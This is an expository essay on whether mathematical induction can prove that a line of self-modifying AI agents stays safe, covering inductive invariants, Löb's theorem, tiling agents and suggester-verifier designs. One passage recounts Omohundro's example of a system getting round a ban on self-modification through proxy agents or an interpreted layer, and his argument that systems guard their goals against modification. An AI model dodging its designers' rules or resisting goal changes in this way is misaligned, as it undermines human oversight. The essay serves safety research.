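# Do Induction Proofs of Safety Hold for Agents That Choose Their Own Successors?

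## Mathematical induction and agents that rewrite themselves

A self-modifying agent is a program that pursues a goal and can change its own code. People write version 0, version 0 writes version 1, version 1 writes version 2, and so on, with no set limit. Nobody can ensure that the whole sequence is safe by inspecting it, because most of the versions do not exist yet. Mathematical induction seems to solve this problem. If people can prove that version 0 is safe and that every safe version produces a safe successor, they can conclude that every version is safe, however many there are.

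The doubt is about how an agent "produces" its successor. In a textbook induction, arithmetic fixes what comes next, so 8 follows 7. A self-modifying agent picks its next version from a huge number that it could write, and it may pick by reasoning that its designers cannot follow. Nobody can write down version 1 before version 0 has picked it, let alone version 40. Whether the proof still holds depends largely on what "safe" means, and on how much one program can prove about another that reasons at least as well as it does.

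### Induction on the natural numbers

Induction is a way to prove that every natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) has some property. The base case proves that 0 has the property, and the inductive step proves that whenever a number n has it, n + 1 does too.

Induction can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. For the base case, adding up no numbers gives 0, which is 0². For the step, suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, so the first n + 1 of them add up to n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². The claim therefore holds for every n, without each case having to be checked separately.

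The conclusion holds for every natural number because each one is finitely many steps above 0. The base case proves the result for 0. Applying the inductive step once proves it for 1, applying it again proves it for 2, and a thousand applications prove it for 1,000.

The inductive step alone proves very little. The claim that n = n + 1 is false for every number, yet its inductive step is valid, because if the claim held for some n, adding 1 to both sides would give n + 1 = n + 2. The proof fails only at the base case, since 0 is not 1. Similarly, an agent design that passes its goals on intact will preserve bad goals as reliably as good ones.

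Induction also uses the function that takes n to n + 1. Each number has exactly one successor, which is known before the proof begins. The step above relied on this when it added 2n + 1.

### Self-modification as building a successor

We can treat every self-modification by a program as the building of a successor, with the original program as the parent. Suppose program A overwrites its own code with program B, so that the machine runs B from then on. A could have got much the same result by writing B onto a second machine and switching itself off. In both cases, A has to judge beforehand what B will do once it runs.

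A practical reason to do so is that rules about self-modification alone are easy to get round. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined designers who give a system a revulsion to changing its own code. The system might then build proxy agents to run the altered computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there. A proof that covered only literal rewriting would miss both. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, found a related gap in one early design for a self-improving program. Under that design, the program would apply one standard to programs it would turn itself into and another to programs it would let replace it in any other way.

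Commenters on the same forum discussed where ordinary learning stops and a new version starts, under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 announcement of research on self-modifying agents. One thought that any agent that takes in information is implicitly modifying itself. Another replied that a calculator stores whatever number someone types in but never acquires new rules for handling numbers. The discussion also raised universal Turing machines, which blur this distinction. They have fixed rules for reading another machine's rules from a tape and following them, so a machine whose rules never change can imitate one whose rules do. The participants did not settle the question, but an induction proof hardly needs it settled. If the proof that version 0 is safe covers everything version 0 might learn, then learning does not create a new version. Anything that proof leaves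 out counts as a successor, and the inductive step has to cover it.

### Fixed rules and chosen successors

Suppose a chess program rewrites itself every night, and the only change is that it examines twice as many positions per move. This fixed rule is a function that determines each agent's one successor in advance, as n + 1 does for numbers. Anyone who has version 0 can write out version 40 today. If doubling the search never makes a safe version unsafe, the induction works as it did for the odd numbers.

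Now suppose the program spends the night searching through possible rewrites and installs one that passes a test, called its acceptance rule. The rule might be weak (the rewrite wins more practice games) or strict (the program has found a proof that the rewrite is safe). The installed rewrite is a chosen successor, and nobody can write out version 40 in advance.

A deterministic program's code and inputs determine which rewrite it will install, so a function from each version to the next still exists. This function is of no use to the person writing the proof, because in general the only way to find its values is to run the program, and the inputs depend on events that have not happened yet.

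Searches can find solutions that nobody had in mind. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. The experiment used a genetic algorithm, a simple search that breeds candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best, for the simple task of making an oscillator. The resulting design used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It did what the task required, but it would have been useless on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

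With capable agents, the difficulty becomes one of principle. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by the same two researchers, argues that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A parent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, without knowing its particular actions. This is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It applies to human designers as well as to parent agents, and it rules out any safety proof that works by listing what later versions will do.

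None of this shows that proof is hopeless where there is choice. Edgar Allan Poe drew a similar inference about chess in an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. As Soares and Fallenstein retell it, Poe granted that Babbage's calculating machine could be a mere mechanism, because each step in algebra necessarily follows from the one before. He concluded that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised mechanical player that works through the tree of all possible moves, so it does not have to predict which one will be played. An induction over chosen successors would similarly have to cover every successor that the parent might accept.

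### Truth, proof and provable provability

Most research on this question is about strict acceptance rules, under which a parent needs a proof before it builds anything. Following this research requires a few terms from logic.

A theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers, and its axioms include induction. ZFC, the usual set theory, is much stronger and suffices for nearly all of mathematics. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A computer can check a proof line by line without understanding what the sentences mean.

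A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Sound theories are consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. Not every consistent theory is sound, as an example below shows.

Logicians write □φ for the sentence "T proves φ", where φ (phi) stands for any sentence. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that "there is a proof of φ in T" becomes a claim about numbers, much like "there is a prime above 100". □φ is therefore a sentence in T's own language, and T can sometimes prove it. The same language can express T's consistency as "not □(0 = 1)".

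φ may be true, provable (T has a proof of φ), or provably provable (T has a proof of □φ). If T contains PA and a computer can recognise its axioms, these three properties relate as follows.

- Whatever T proves, it also provably proves. Given an actual proof of φ, T can retrace the line-by-line check and so prove □φ.
- Truth does not guarantee provability. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the sentence "T is consistent" is then true and T has no proof of it.
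- Provability guarantees truth only if T is sound.
- Provable provability does not always guarantee even provability.

A theory can be consistent and still unsound, meaning that it proves false statements. Suppose PA is consistent, and add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The new axiom produces no contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel ruled out. The enlarged theory proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, but it does not prove 0 = 1. An agent that reasoned with this theory would hold false beliefs about its own proofs without ever deriving a contradiction.

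These distinctions matter when a parent, which acts on what its own theory proves, considers a successor that will do whatever the successor proves to be safe. The parent does not yet have the successor's proofs. It knows at most that the successor will act only on sentences φ for which □φ holds. To conclude φ, it needs "if □φ, then φ". The collection of all such statements, one for each φ, is the soundness schema for T. *AI reflection problem* states the idea informally: "If a sentence is provable then it is true".

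For any particular list of sentences, T can prove "if this list proves φ, then φ", because T can check whether the list is a proof of φ. If it is, T can use the list to prove φ, and the statement follows. If it isn't, T can prove that it isn't, and the statement follows because its first half is false. But the parent has to decide before the successor has found any proofs, so it needs the statement for all possible proofs at once, and by Löb's theorem a consistent theory cannot prove that about itself for every φ.

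### Where the question came from

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, already included the idea that a machine might improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that such improvements might build on one another and lead to an "intelligence explosion". Neither the proposal nor Good addressed what a machine would have to prove about its next version.

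In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He accepted that the machine must pass up improvements whose value it cannot prove, but he did not think this much of a loss, because humans cannot do much without a proof either.

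A few years later Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. In his lecture he reasoned that a change that subtly alters a system's goals may lead it to behave very badly, judged by its current goals, for the whole of its future. Future versions will also want to modify themselves, so the present version has reason to make its goals explicit enough to survive all the later changes. This argument is about what an agent would want, and he allowed for some odd exceptions. An agent might want to pass on its goals and still be unable to prove that a given successor will pursue them.

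The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a talk on that inability at the 2011 Singularity Summit. He asked how to build an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself based on them, without losing the ability to make such changes. Participants in the *AI reflection problem* thread found that people had debated the problem on a mailing list about seven years earlier, and one participant complained that the knowledge was badly organised.

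*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, gave the problem its present form in June 2013. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like a tile. The straightforward way of formalising them runs into Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought the underlying puzzles remained, and they had only a crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities.

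Engineers mostly rely on tests, but the forum announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues for proof because a test leaves some chance of disaster, and an agent relying on tests takes that chance again at every modification. A proof from true axioms has no such recurring risk. The announcement concedes that the formal agents work very differently from a realistic AI, but defends studying them by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and will not build a good player with limited power either.

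One commenter disagreed, replying that so many models of a future AI were possible that work on any single one would probably never matter, and that one could just as well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy. The objection has held up fairly well in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but does not require a proof before each rewrite. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that it scores new versions on tasks instead. The objection has less force against the logical question, which arises for any agent that must have grounds for trusting its successor before the successor acts. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up that question for agents that weigh probabilities and maximise expected utility rather than demand proof, and sketches conditions under which such agents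 keep their properties from one version to the next.

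## The form of induction that allows for choice

Induction can handle choice if a relation takes the place of the function from n to n + 1. Let R(x, y) mean "x may build y", where "may" covers every successor that x's acceptance rule lets through. An agent can stand in this relation to one successor, to millions or to none. The general form has two premises:

- The first agent has property P.
- Whenever x has P and R(x, y) holds, y has P too.

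The conclusion is that P holds of every agent that the first one can reach in finitely many steps of building.

The proof is an ordinary induction on the number of steps. The first agent reaches only itself in zero steps, and it has P. Suppose every agent reachable in n steps has P, and let y be any agent reachable in n + 1 steps. Then there is an agent x, reachable in n steps, that may build y. Since x has P, so does y.

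Computer scientists call a property that meets both premises an inductive invariant. Verus' *Invariants* explains that users of this program verifier can show that a system never leaves some set of states by proving the same two conditions.

A fixed rule is the special case in which each x has exactly one y. If s(x) is that one successor, the second premise becomes "if x has P, then s(x) has P", which is the step from n to n + 1 in the proof about odd numbers. Induction is still valid when the parent chooses its successor, but the step must then be proved for every successor the parent is permitted to build, including those it will never build.

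This also covers a deterministic program whose next version depends on future events. According to lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL, a system whose inputs determine every move can have several possible moves when it is described without those inputs. The designers of a self-modifying agent don't know its future inputs, so their R has to include the successor that each possible sequence of inputs would produce.

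The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* gives an example with free choice. A robot starts at the point (0, 5) on a grid, and at each step it moves either one square north or one square diagonally southeast. Whichever moves it chooses, it can never enter a circle of radius 3 around the origin. A move north raises x + y by 1, and a move southeast leaves x + y unchanged because it adds 1 to x and takes 1 from y. Since x + y starts at 5, "x + y is at least 5" is an inductive invariant. Inside the circle, x + y never exceeds about 4.2, so the robot stays out.

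The property people care about, "outside the circle", is true of every position the robot can reach, but it is not an inductive invariant. The point (0, −4) lies outside the circle, and one move north from there leads to (0, −3), which counts as inside. The robot can never reach (0, −4), but knowing only that the robot is outside the circle doesn't rule that point out. The solution is to strengthen the property, which means replacing it with a narrower one that excludes positions like (0, −4).

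### Why acting safely is not enough

With agents, the troublesome case may be one that the first agent really can reach. Take three programs:

- A acts safely, and may build another copy of A or build B.
- B acts safely, and may build C.
- C acts unsafely.

A's acceptance rule might be "build anything that acts safely", which sounds reasonable and allows A to build B. But acting safely is not an inductive invariant, because although A and B both act safely, B may build C, which does not.

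Choosing a different property cannot fix the proof, because no inductive invariant contains A and only agents that act safely. A may build B, and B may build C, so any inductive invariant that contains A also contains B and C, and C does not act safely. The robot's designers could leave the robot as it was and improve the proof, but A's designers have to change A. Once A's acceptance rule excludes B, A may build only copies of A, and "is a copy of A" is an inductive invariant.

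A might never have picked B, in which case the original A would have been harmless. This is consistent with the argument above. But a proof could use the fact that A would never pick B only if someone had established it beforehand, and then R would no longer include the pair (A, B). An outsider who cannot predict A's choices has to count every successor that A's rule permits.

Looking further ahead does not solve the problem either. Suppose A checks that a successor and everything it may build act safely. That excludes B but allows a program that may build B. However many generations A checks, a longer chain could end in C.

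### A property defined in terms of itself

A needs to check whether a successor "acts safely and may build only agents with this same property". I call such agents good. This definition is circular, and it doesn't settle whether some agents are good. For example, the repaired A may build only copies of itself. If A is good, the definition fits, because A acts safely and may build only good agents. If A is not good, the definition fits equally well, because A may build an agent that is not good.

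The way out is to take the largest set of agents that fits. Call a set self-supporting if every member acts safely and may build only members. For the repaired A, the set containing just A is self-supporting. Now pool all the self-supporting sets into one big set, G. Two facts make G the right reading of "good":

- Every agent in G acts safely and may build only agents in G. Each member came from some self-supporting set, and everything it may build is in that same set.
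- Every agent that acts safely and may build only agents in G is itself in G. Adding such an agent to G would give another self-supporting set, and G already contains all of those.

So the members of G are exactly the agents that act safely and may build only members of G. G is called the greatest fixed point of the definition. It is a fixed point because applying the definition to G gives back G, and it is the greatest because no larger set has this property.

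The smallest set that fits would be a poor choice because it would exclude A. It would contain the safe agents that build nothing, then the safe agents that build only those, and so on, but A's line of copies never ends. One standard form of induction has a similar restriction. Dijkstra (1996), in *Mathematical induction's fixpoint*, states induction for relations that contain no endless chains. "May build" has endless chains if even one program can copy itself, so the proof at the start of this section counts steps instead.

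G also has a non-circular definition. An agent is in G exactly when no finite chain of permitted successors leads from it to an agent that acts unsafely. *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 forum post about programs that approve their own successors, defines "good" this way, in terms of all finite chains, and calls the idea "coinductive". Coinduction is the counterpart of induction for things that may never end.

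*Model Checking with Inductive Invariants* (TU Graz slides, 2026) describes the smallest suitable invariant as the set of states the system can reach, and the largest as G, the set of states from which it cannot reach a bad one. A suitable inductive invariant exists exactly when the system is safe. So if a line of agents is safe whatever its members choose, some inductive invariant captures that, and any failure to prove it comes from the difficulty of finding the invariant or checking the step. For a capable agent, nobody can list the agents it might reach or compute G, so designers need an invariant between these two extremes that they can check.

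### The objection from Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Being good seems to be such a property.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that must never open a certain safe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is short and easy to read, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture. The same trick works with any computation, because one can write a program that runs the computation and opens the safe if it finishes. A method that recognised every safe program would therefore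 also recognise every computation that never finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that. Unsafe programs are easier to recognise, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see the safe open.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, directs the objection at the inductive step. The paper models self-modification as a function from each program to its next version. If the function turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next version will keep its present status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status". The function is a fixed rule, so the undecidability does not come from choice. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is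 possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

The theorem is right, but this conclusion does not follow from it. Consider programs that answer numbered requests with numbers, and call a program safe if it answers every request. Suppose each new version begins by working out the old version's answer to request 0. If that answer is even, the new version adds 2 to each of the old version's answers. If it is odd, the new version never answers anything. Under this rule some safe programs, such as the one that always answers 1, have unsafe successors, and the rule also meets the theorem's other conditions. If we start with the program that always answers 0, its first descendant always answers 2, the next always answers 4, and so on, so the behaviour changes at every step. But "always gives the same even number" is still an inductive invariant, and it guarantees that every descendant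 is safe.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but an induction needs a proof about only one set of programs, and the designers can pick the set. A parent doesn't have to build every safe successor, so it can refuse every program it fails to verify, however many of them are safe. Pérez-Acle makes the general point that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing unsafe, not a way to classify every program.

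Some existing software works like this. The eBPF verifier lets an extension program run in the core of an operating system only if it can prove the program safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

A checker that never certifies an unsafe program always rejects some safe ones. For any such checker, one can write a program q that searches for the checker's certificate for q and does something forbidden if it finds one. If a certificate existed, q would be unsafe and the checker would have certified it. So no certificate exists, and the checker rejects q even though q keeps searching without ever doing harm. The code of q is longer than the checker's by a roughly fixed amount, which was under 1,000 characters when Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers.

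How many safe successors this rules out in practice depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle went through all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small machine language, and reliable checks certified 98.2% of them as safe. Cruder tests reject a larger share of safe systems as the systems grow. Admitting only systems that contain no forbidden operation let through 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. None of these programs resembles an AI. However, a parent can write its successor to be easy to verify, and write the proof alongside it, instead of checking arbitrary programs.

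A successor is hard to certify if it will do some verifying of its own. The parent must show that whatever the successor later accepts will also be good, and by Löb's theorem it generally cannot show this if both reason with the same theory. One response is to hand down a single checker that no generation may alter. Another is to look for an acceptance rule that requires the parent to prove less.

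### The rule "cannot lose in fewer steps"

A forum user called cousin_it found a rule of that kind for a toy problem, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). People ask a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or, given the source code of a program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. "Winner" corresponds to "good", with saying yes to chocolate in place of acting safely. X also has an imaginary device that tells it whether PA proves any given sentence.

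Several simple programs take the chocolate and win. One refuses every successor, and so never improves. Another accepts only exact copies of itself, so it cannot change even one character of its code. A third accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. This program is more flexible, but it does not accept itself. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and the program would accept successors that refuse chocolate. A proof in PA that the program is a winner would therefore yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel ruled out.

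X could instead accept Y whenever PA proves φ, the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", but it would then accept every loser as well as itself. It accepts itself because φ is trivial when Y is X. Now let Y be any agent. If PA proves φ, then X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, and φ is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, any theory that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence. So PA proves φ, and X accepts Y, even if Y always refuses chocolate.

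The rule that works counts the steps it takes a program to lose. A program loses in one step if it rejects chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that rejects chocolate, in three if it accepts a program that accepts a program that rejects chocolate, and so on. X always accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose in n steps, then neither can Y.

An outsider can show by induction on n that X is a winner:

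- Base case: X cannot lose in one step, because it always says yes to chocolate.
- Inductive step: suppose X cannot lose in n steps, and let Y be any program that X accepts. PA proves that if X cannot lose in n steps, then neither can Y. Assuming that PA is sound, this is true, so Y cannot lose in n steps. Since that goes for every Y that X accepts, X cannot lose in n + 1 steps.

The outsider's inductive step assumes that PA is sound when it goes from "PA proves it" to "it is true", and it needs this assumption for every n and every Y. Someone reasoning in ZFC can complete the argument, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. PA cannot prove its own soundness, and it cannot prove that this X is a winner, just as it could not for the program that demanded a proof of winning.

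X still accepts itself. When Y is X, PA has to prove that if X cannot lose in n steps, then X cannot lose in n steps, which is a tautology. X also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, because a program that cannot lose at all cannot lose in fewer steps than X. The rule compares X with its successor and does not require PA to prove that X itself is any good. The base case covers that, and the designer secures it by writing a program that accepts chocolate.

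One reader thought the rule failed when Y runs X to completion and then says no to chocolate. Y takes longer than X to do anything, so it seems unable to lose in fewer steps than X. The reply was that steps count generations, not computing time, so this Y loses in one step however long it takes to act.

A comment on the post gives another rule, which someone named Wei had proposed by email: accept Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. This rule has an explicit inductive invariant, the set containing X and everything X accepts. If PA is sound, every program in the set says yes to chocolate and accepts only members of the set. X also accepts itself under this rule. The drawback is that the range of acceptable successors can shrink from one generation to the next but never grow. According to the comment, the step-counting rule accepts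 at least one program that Wei's rule rejects.

*Working through a small tiling result* gets self-acceptance in the same toy problem by redefining "good". A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, a proof exists that the successor is good in this same sense. X accepts any successor it can prove good, and it can prove itself good because it accepts nothing without such a proof. X has shown only that future proofs will exist, and it again takes an outsider who trusts the theory to conclude that the chocolate is safe forever. The post also describes a program that X rejects because it accepts a successor after finding only a proof that the successor can be proved good. Provable provability does not guarantee provability, so X cannot show that the required proof will exist.

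## Löb's theorem: why an agent cannot vouch for a successor that reasons as it does

Suppose an agent takes an action, including building a successor, only when it has a proof in some theory T that the action is safe. An outsider who believes that T is sound can show that the agent never does anything unsafe, because everything it does has a safety proof in T, and whatever T proves is true. The same argument covers every successor that follows the same rule, so the induction holds whichever successors the agents choose.

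The agent has a harder job than the outsider because it must prove inside T that building a successor is safe before it builds one. The natural proof is the outsider's argument applied to the successor, but that argument assumes that T is sound, which T cannot prove about itself. This doesn't make the agent dangerous, and the outsider's induction is still valid. But if the agent can never justify a successor, the induction covers only the first agent.

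### Trusting a successor without predicting it

In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) illustrates the Vingean principle with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. The same kind of reasoning applies within a single agent. A chess program that spends another minute thinking cannot know its thoughts in advance, but it needs some reason to expect them to help it win.

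In the formal research, the principle allows a parent to refer to its successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers". For example, the parent may use the premise "every action that the successor takes will have a safety proof", but not "the successor will open the window at noon".

A parent that doesn't know what its successor will do needs the soundness schema, because it has to reason about every proof that the successor might find. If the parent knew the successor's next action and the proof behind it, it could check that proof and reach the conclusion itself, without assuming that T is sound. The chess program that doubles its search every night is also easy to handle, because T can describe all the later versions and prove things about them by ordinary induction.

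According to MIRI, the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the Vingean principle. The usual calculation of the expected utility of building a successor requires the parent to know what the successor would do in each situation. MIRI therefore studies agents that use formal proofs. It considers them the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor, although it thinks real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

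### The parent's argument, line by line

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a parent A1 that wants to build a successor A0. A simplified version of their derivation follows.

Let G be the goal, for example that a certain safe stays shut. Both agents reason with T. Each takes an action only if it has found a proof in T of "if I take this action, then G", and takes no action if it finds no such proof. A1 is considering whether to build A0 and then do nothing else, so it needs a proof in T of "if I build A0, then G". It supposes that it has built A0, and writes b → G for "if A0 takes action b, then G". Then it argues:

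1. Either A0 takes no action, or it takes some action b.
2. If A0 takes no action, then G.
3. If A0 takes action b, then T proves b → G.
4. If T proves b → G, then b → G.
5. So if A0 takes action b, then G.
6. So G holds in either case.

Line 1 is plain logic. Line 2 is a fact about the surroundings: the safe is shut now, and nobody else will touch it. If the goal required action, such as opening the safe by Tuesday, line 2 would normally be false. A1 would then have to either ensure the goal is reached even if A0 does nothing, or prove that A0 will act.

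A1 gets line 3 by reading A0's code, which contains the rule about proofs. Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4. If A0 takes b, then T proves b → G, so b → G is true, and since A0 takes b, G follows. Line 6 combines lines 1, 2 and 5.

Only line 4 needs the soundness schema, □(b → G) → (b → G). A1 needs this schema for every action that A0 might take. An outsider who believes that T is sound accepts it at once, but A1 has to prove it in T.

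### Löb's theorem and its proof

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a short argument that no consistent theory of this kind proves its whole soundness schema. A method due to Gödel produces a sentence γ for which T proves "γ if and only if T does not prove γ". Suppose T also proves the schema. Then T proves □γ → γ. By the construction of γ, T also proves □γ → not γ. Together these give "not □γ", which is equivalent to γ, so T proves γ. But whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in T. T therefore proves both □γ and "not □γ", so it is inconsistent.

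The argument shows that something in the schema is unprovable, but it leaves open the possibility that only peculiar sentences like γ cause trouble. If so, A1 could still have line 4, because b → G is about a safe and has nothing peculiar about it. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

So if T does not prove φ, it does not prove □φ → φ either. As before, T is any theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise. The proof uses three facts about provability:

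- (a) If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ.
- (b) T proves that if □(ψ → χ) and □ψ, then □χ.
- (c) T proves □ψ → □□ψ.

ψ (psi) and χ (chi) stand for any sentences. Fact (b) holds because a proof of ψ → χ and a proof of ψ can be combined into a proof of χ. Fact (c) is fact (a) proved inside T.

The proof also needs a sentence L for which T proves "L if and only if (□L → φ)". The method that produced γ also produces L. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of the following:

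1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by (a) from step 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by (b) from step 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by (b) from step 3.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from step 6 and the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
8. L, from step 7 and the construction of L.
9. □L, by (a) from step 8.
10. φ, from steps 7 and 9.

The assumption comes in only at step 7. The first six steps hold for any φ.

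If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to "T is consistent". Löb's theorem therefore implies that if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The obstacle

When φ is b → G for an action b, Löb's theorem shows that T proves line 4 only if T already proves b → G. This could happen either because b is harmless or because T can prove that A0 will not take b.

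Let b be the action of opening the safe, which is not harmless. A1 would have to prove that A0 will never find a proof in T that opening the safe leaves it shut. Such a proof would exist if T were inconsistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency. If A0 has limited time, A1 could check that none of the proofs A0 has time to examine is of this kind. But then A1 would be doing A0's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

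This is the Löbian obstacle, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as an agent's inability to trust later agents that share its axioms, where trust means a formal proof that their conclusions will be true. A1 could not use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle does not depend on the successor being smarter or having a different design.

Adding the missing schema to the axioms does not solve the problem. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares noted that one can construct a theory that extends ZFC and includes the soundness schema for itself. By Löb's theorem, that theory proves every sentence, so an agent that used it could justify any action. The same kind of trust also lets an agent put off a task forever, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox.

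*AI reflection problem* also discusses having the parent check only that its successor's theory proves the same sentences as its own, which is trivial for a copy. One participant objected that, to act on this check, the agent would have to accept actions that are good if its theory is consistent. It could then copy its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that let it do so, because it could not prove that such actions are good without assuming consistency. Such an agent in effect reasons with T plus the axiom "T is consistent", and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

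### Is it enough to demand a safety proof?

Some readers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. In a LessWrong discussion, a critic who had worked on program verification proposed that a self-modifying program should accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. The critic conceded that this excludes safe changes that have no such proof, but thought the program could stick to changes that are easy to verify.

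A researcher on the problem replied that the work had started from this obvious strategy, and that the difficulty did not concern safe changes that lack proofs. The critic had in effect argued that the program would stay safe because it would accept only changes with a safety proof. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that a safety proof guarantees safety, and the program needs the same reasoning when it builds a successor. People who build the first AI in a long line cannot study the design of the millionth, which a much smarter AI will have built on principles they do not understand, so they have to argue in general terms that each AI builds only safe successors. The first AI is not smart enough to study that design either, so it needs the same general argument about the second, and Löb's theorem prevents it from making this argument in its own theory.

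The critic wanted a concrete example because the argument was very abstract, human reasoning did not seem to run into any such obstacle, and experience with program analysis pointed the other way. The researcher could offer only toy models, since nobody could write down a real self-rewriting AI of the relevant kind. The researcher agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that it could give enough confidence for billions of successive changes, and knew of no way to get that much confidence without formal proof. A convincing case that ordinary reasoning was enough would have made the obstacle seem less important. So part of the dispute was about how reliable reasoning without proofs can be, which logic alone does not settle.

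Another participant described a robot that bakes cakes inside a box, which also contains a red button that kills a puppy when pressed. A safety module vetoes any plan that carries a real risk of pressing the button, including plans to rewrite the robot's code. The participant asked whether the module would veto replacing one sorting algorithm with a better one.

Whether the Löbian obstacle arises depends on the module's acceptance rule. If the module requires a proof in T that the new program is safe, and the new program will also rely on proofs in T, the usual argument for approving it fails. The same argument fails for the old program, so it does not help that the two behave alike. If the module only requires a proof that the new program is at least as safe as the old one, it can approve the change by proving that both algorithms sort correctly. The rule "cannot lose in fewer steps" avoids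 the obstacle similarly.

### Suggester-verifier agents

The agents A1 and A0 are very simple. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more useful design, the suggester-verifier agent, which has three parts:

- The fallback policy f gives a default action f(o) for each observation o. It might always be "do nothing".
- The suggester may be very intelligent, but nobody has to trust it. It proposes an action a and a proof in T that a is at least as good as the default.
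- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the default action.

Let EU(o, a) be the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. The suggester has to prove the target theorem,

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

The agent only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to calculate these numbers. An outsider who believes that T is sound can see that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is. Fallenstein and Soares remark that doing nothing is at least unlikely to destroy the world, but whether the agent does any good depends on the suggester.

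In this model, rewriting the agent's code and leaving it unchanged are both actions like any other. The agent treats its future self as part of the world, so it cannot trust that future self without justification.

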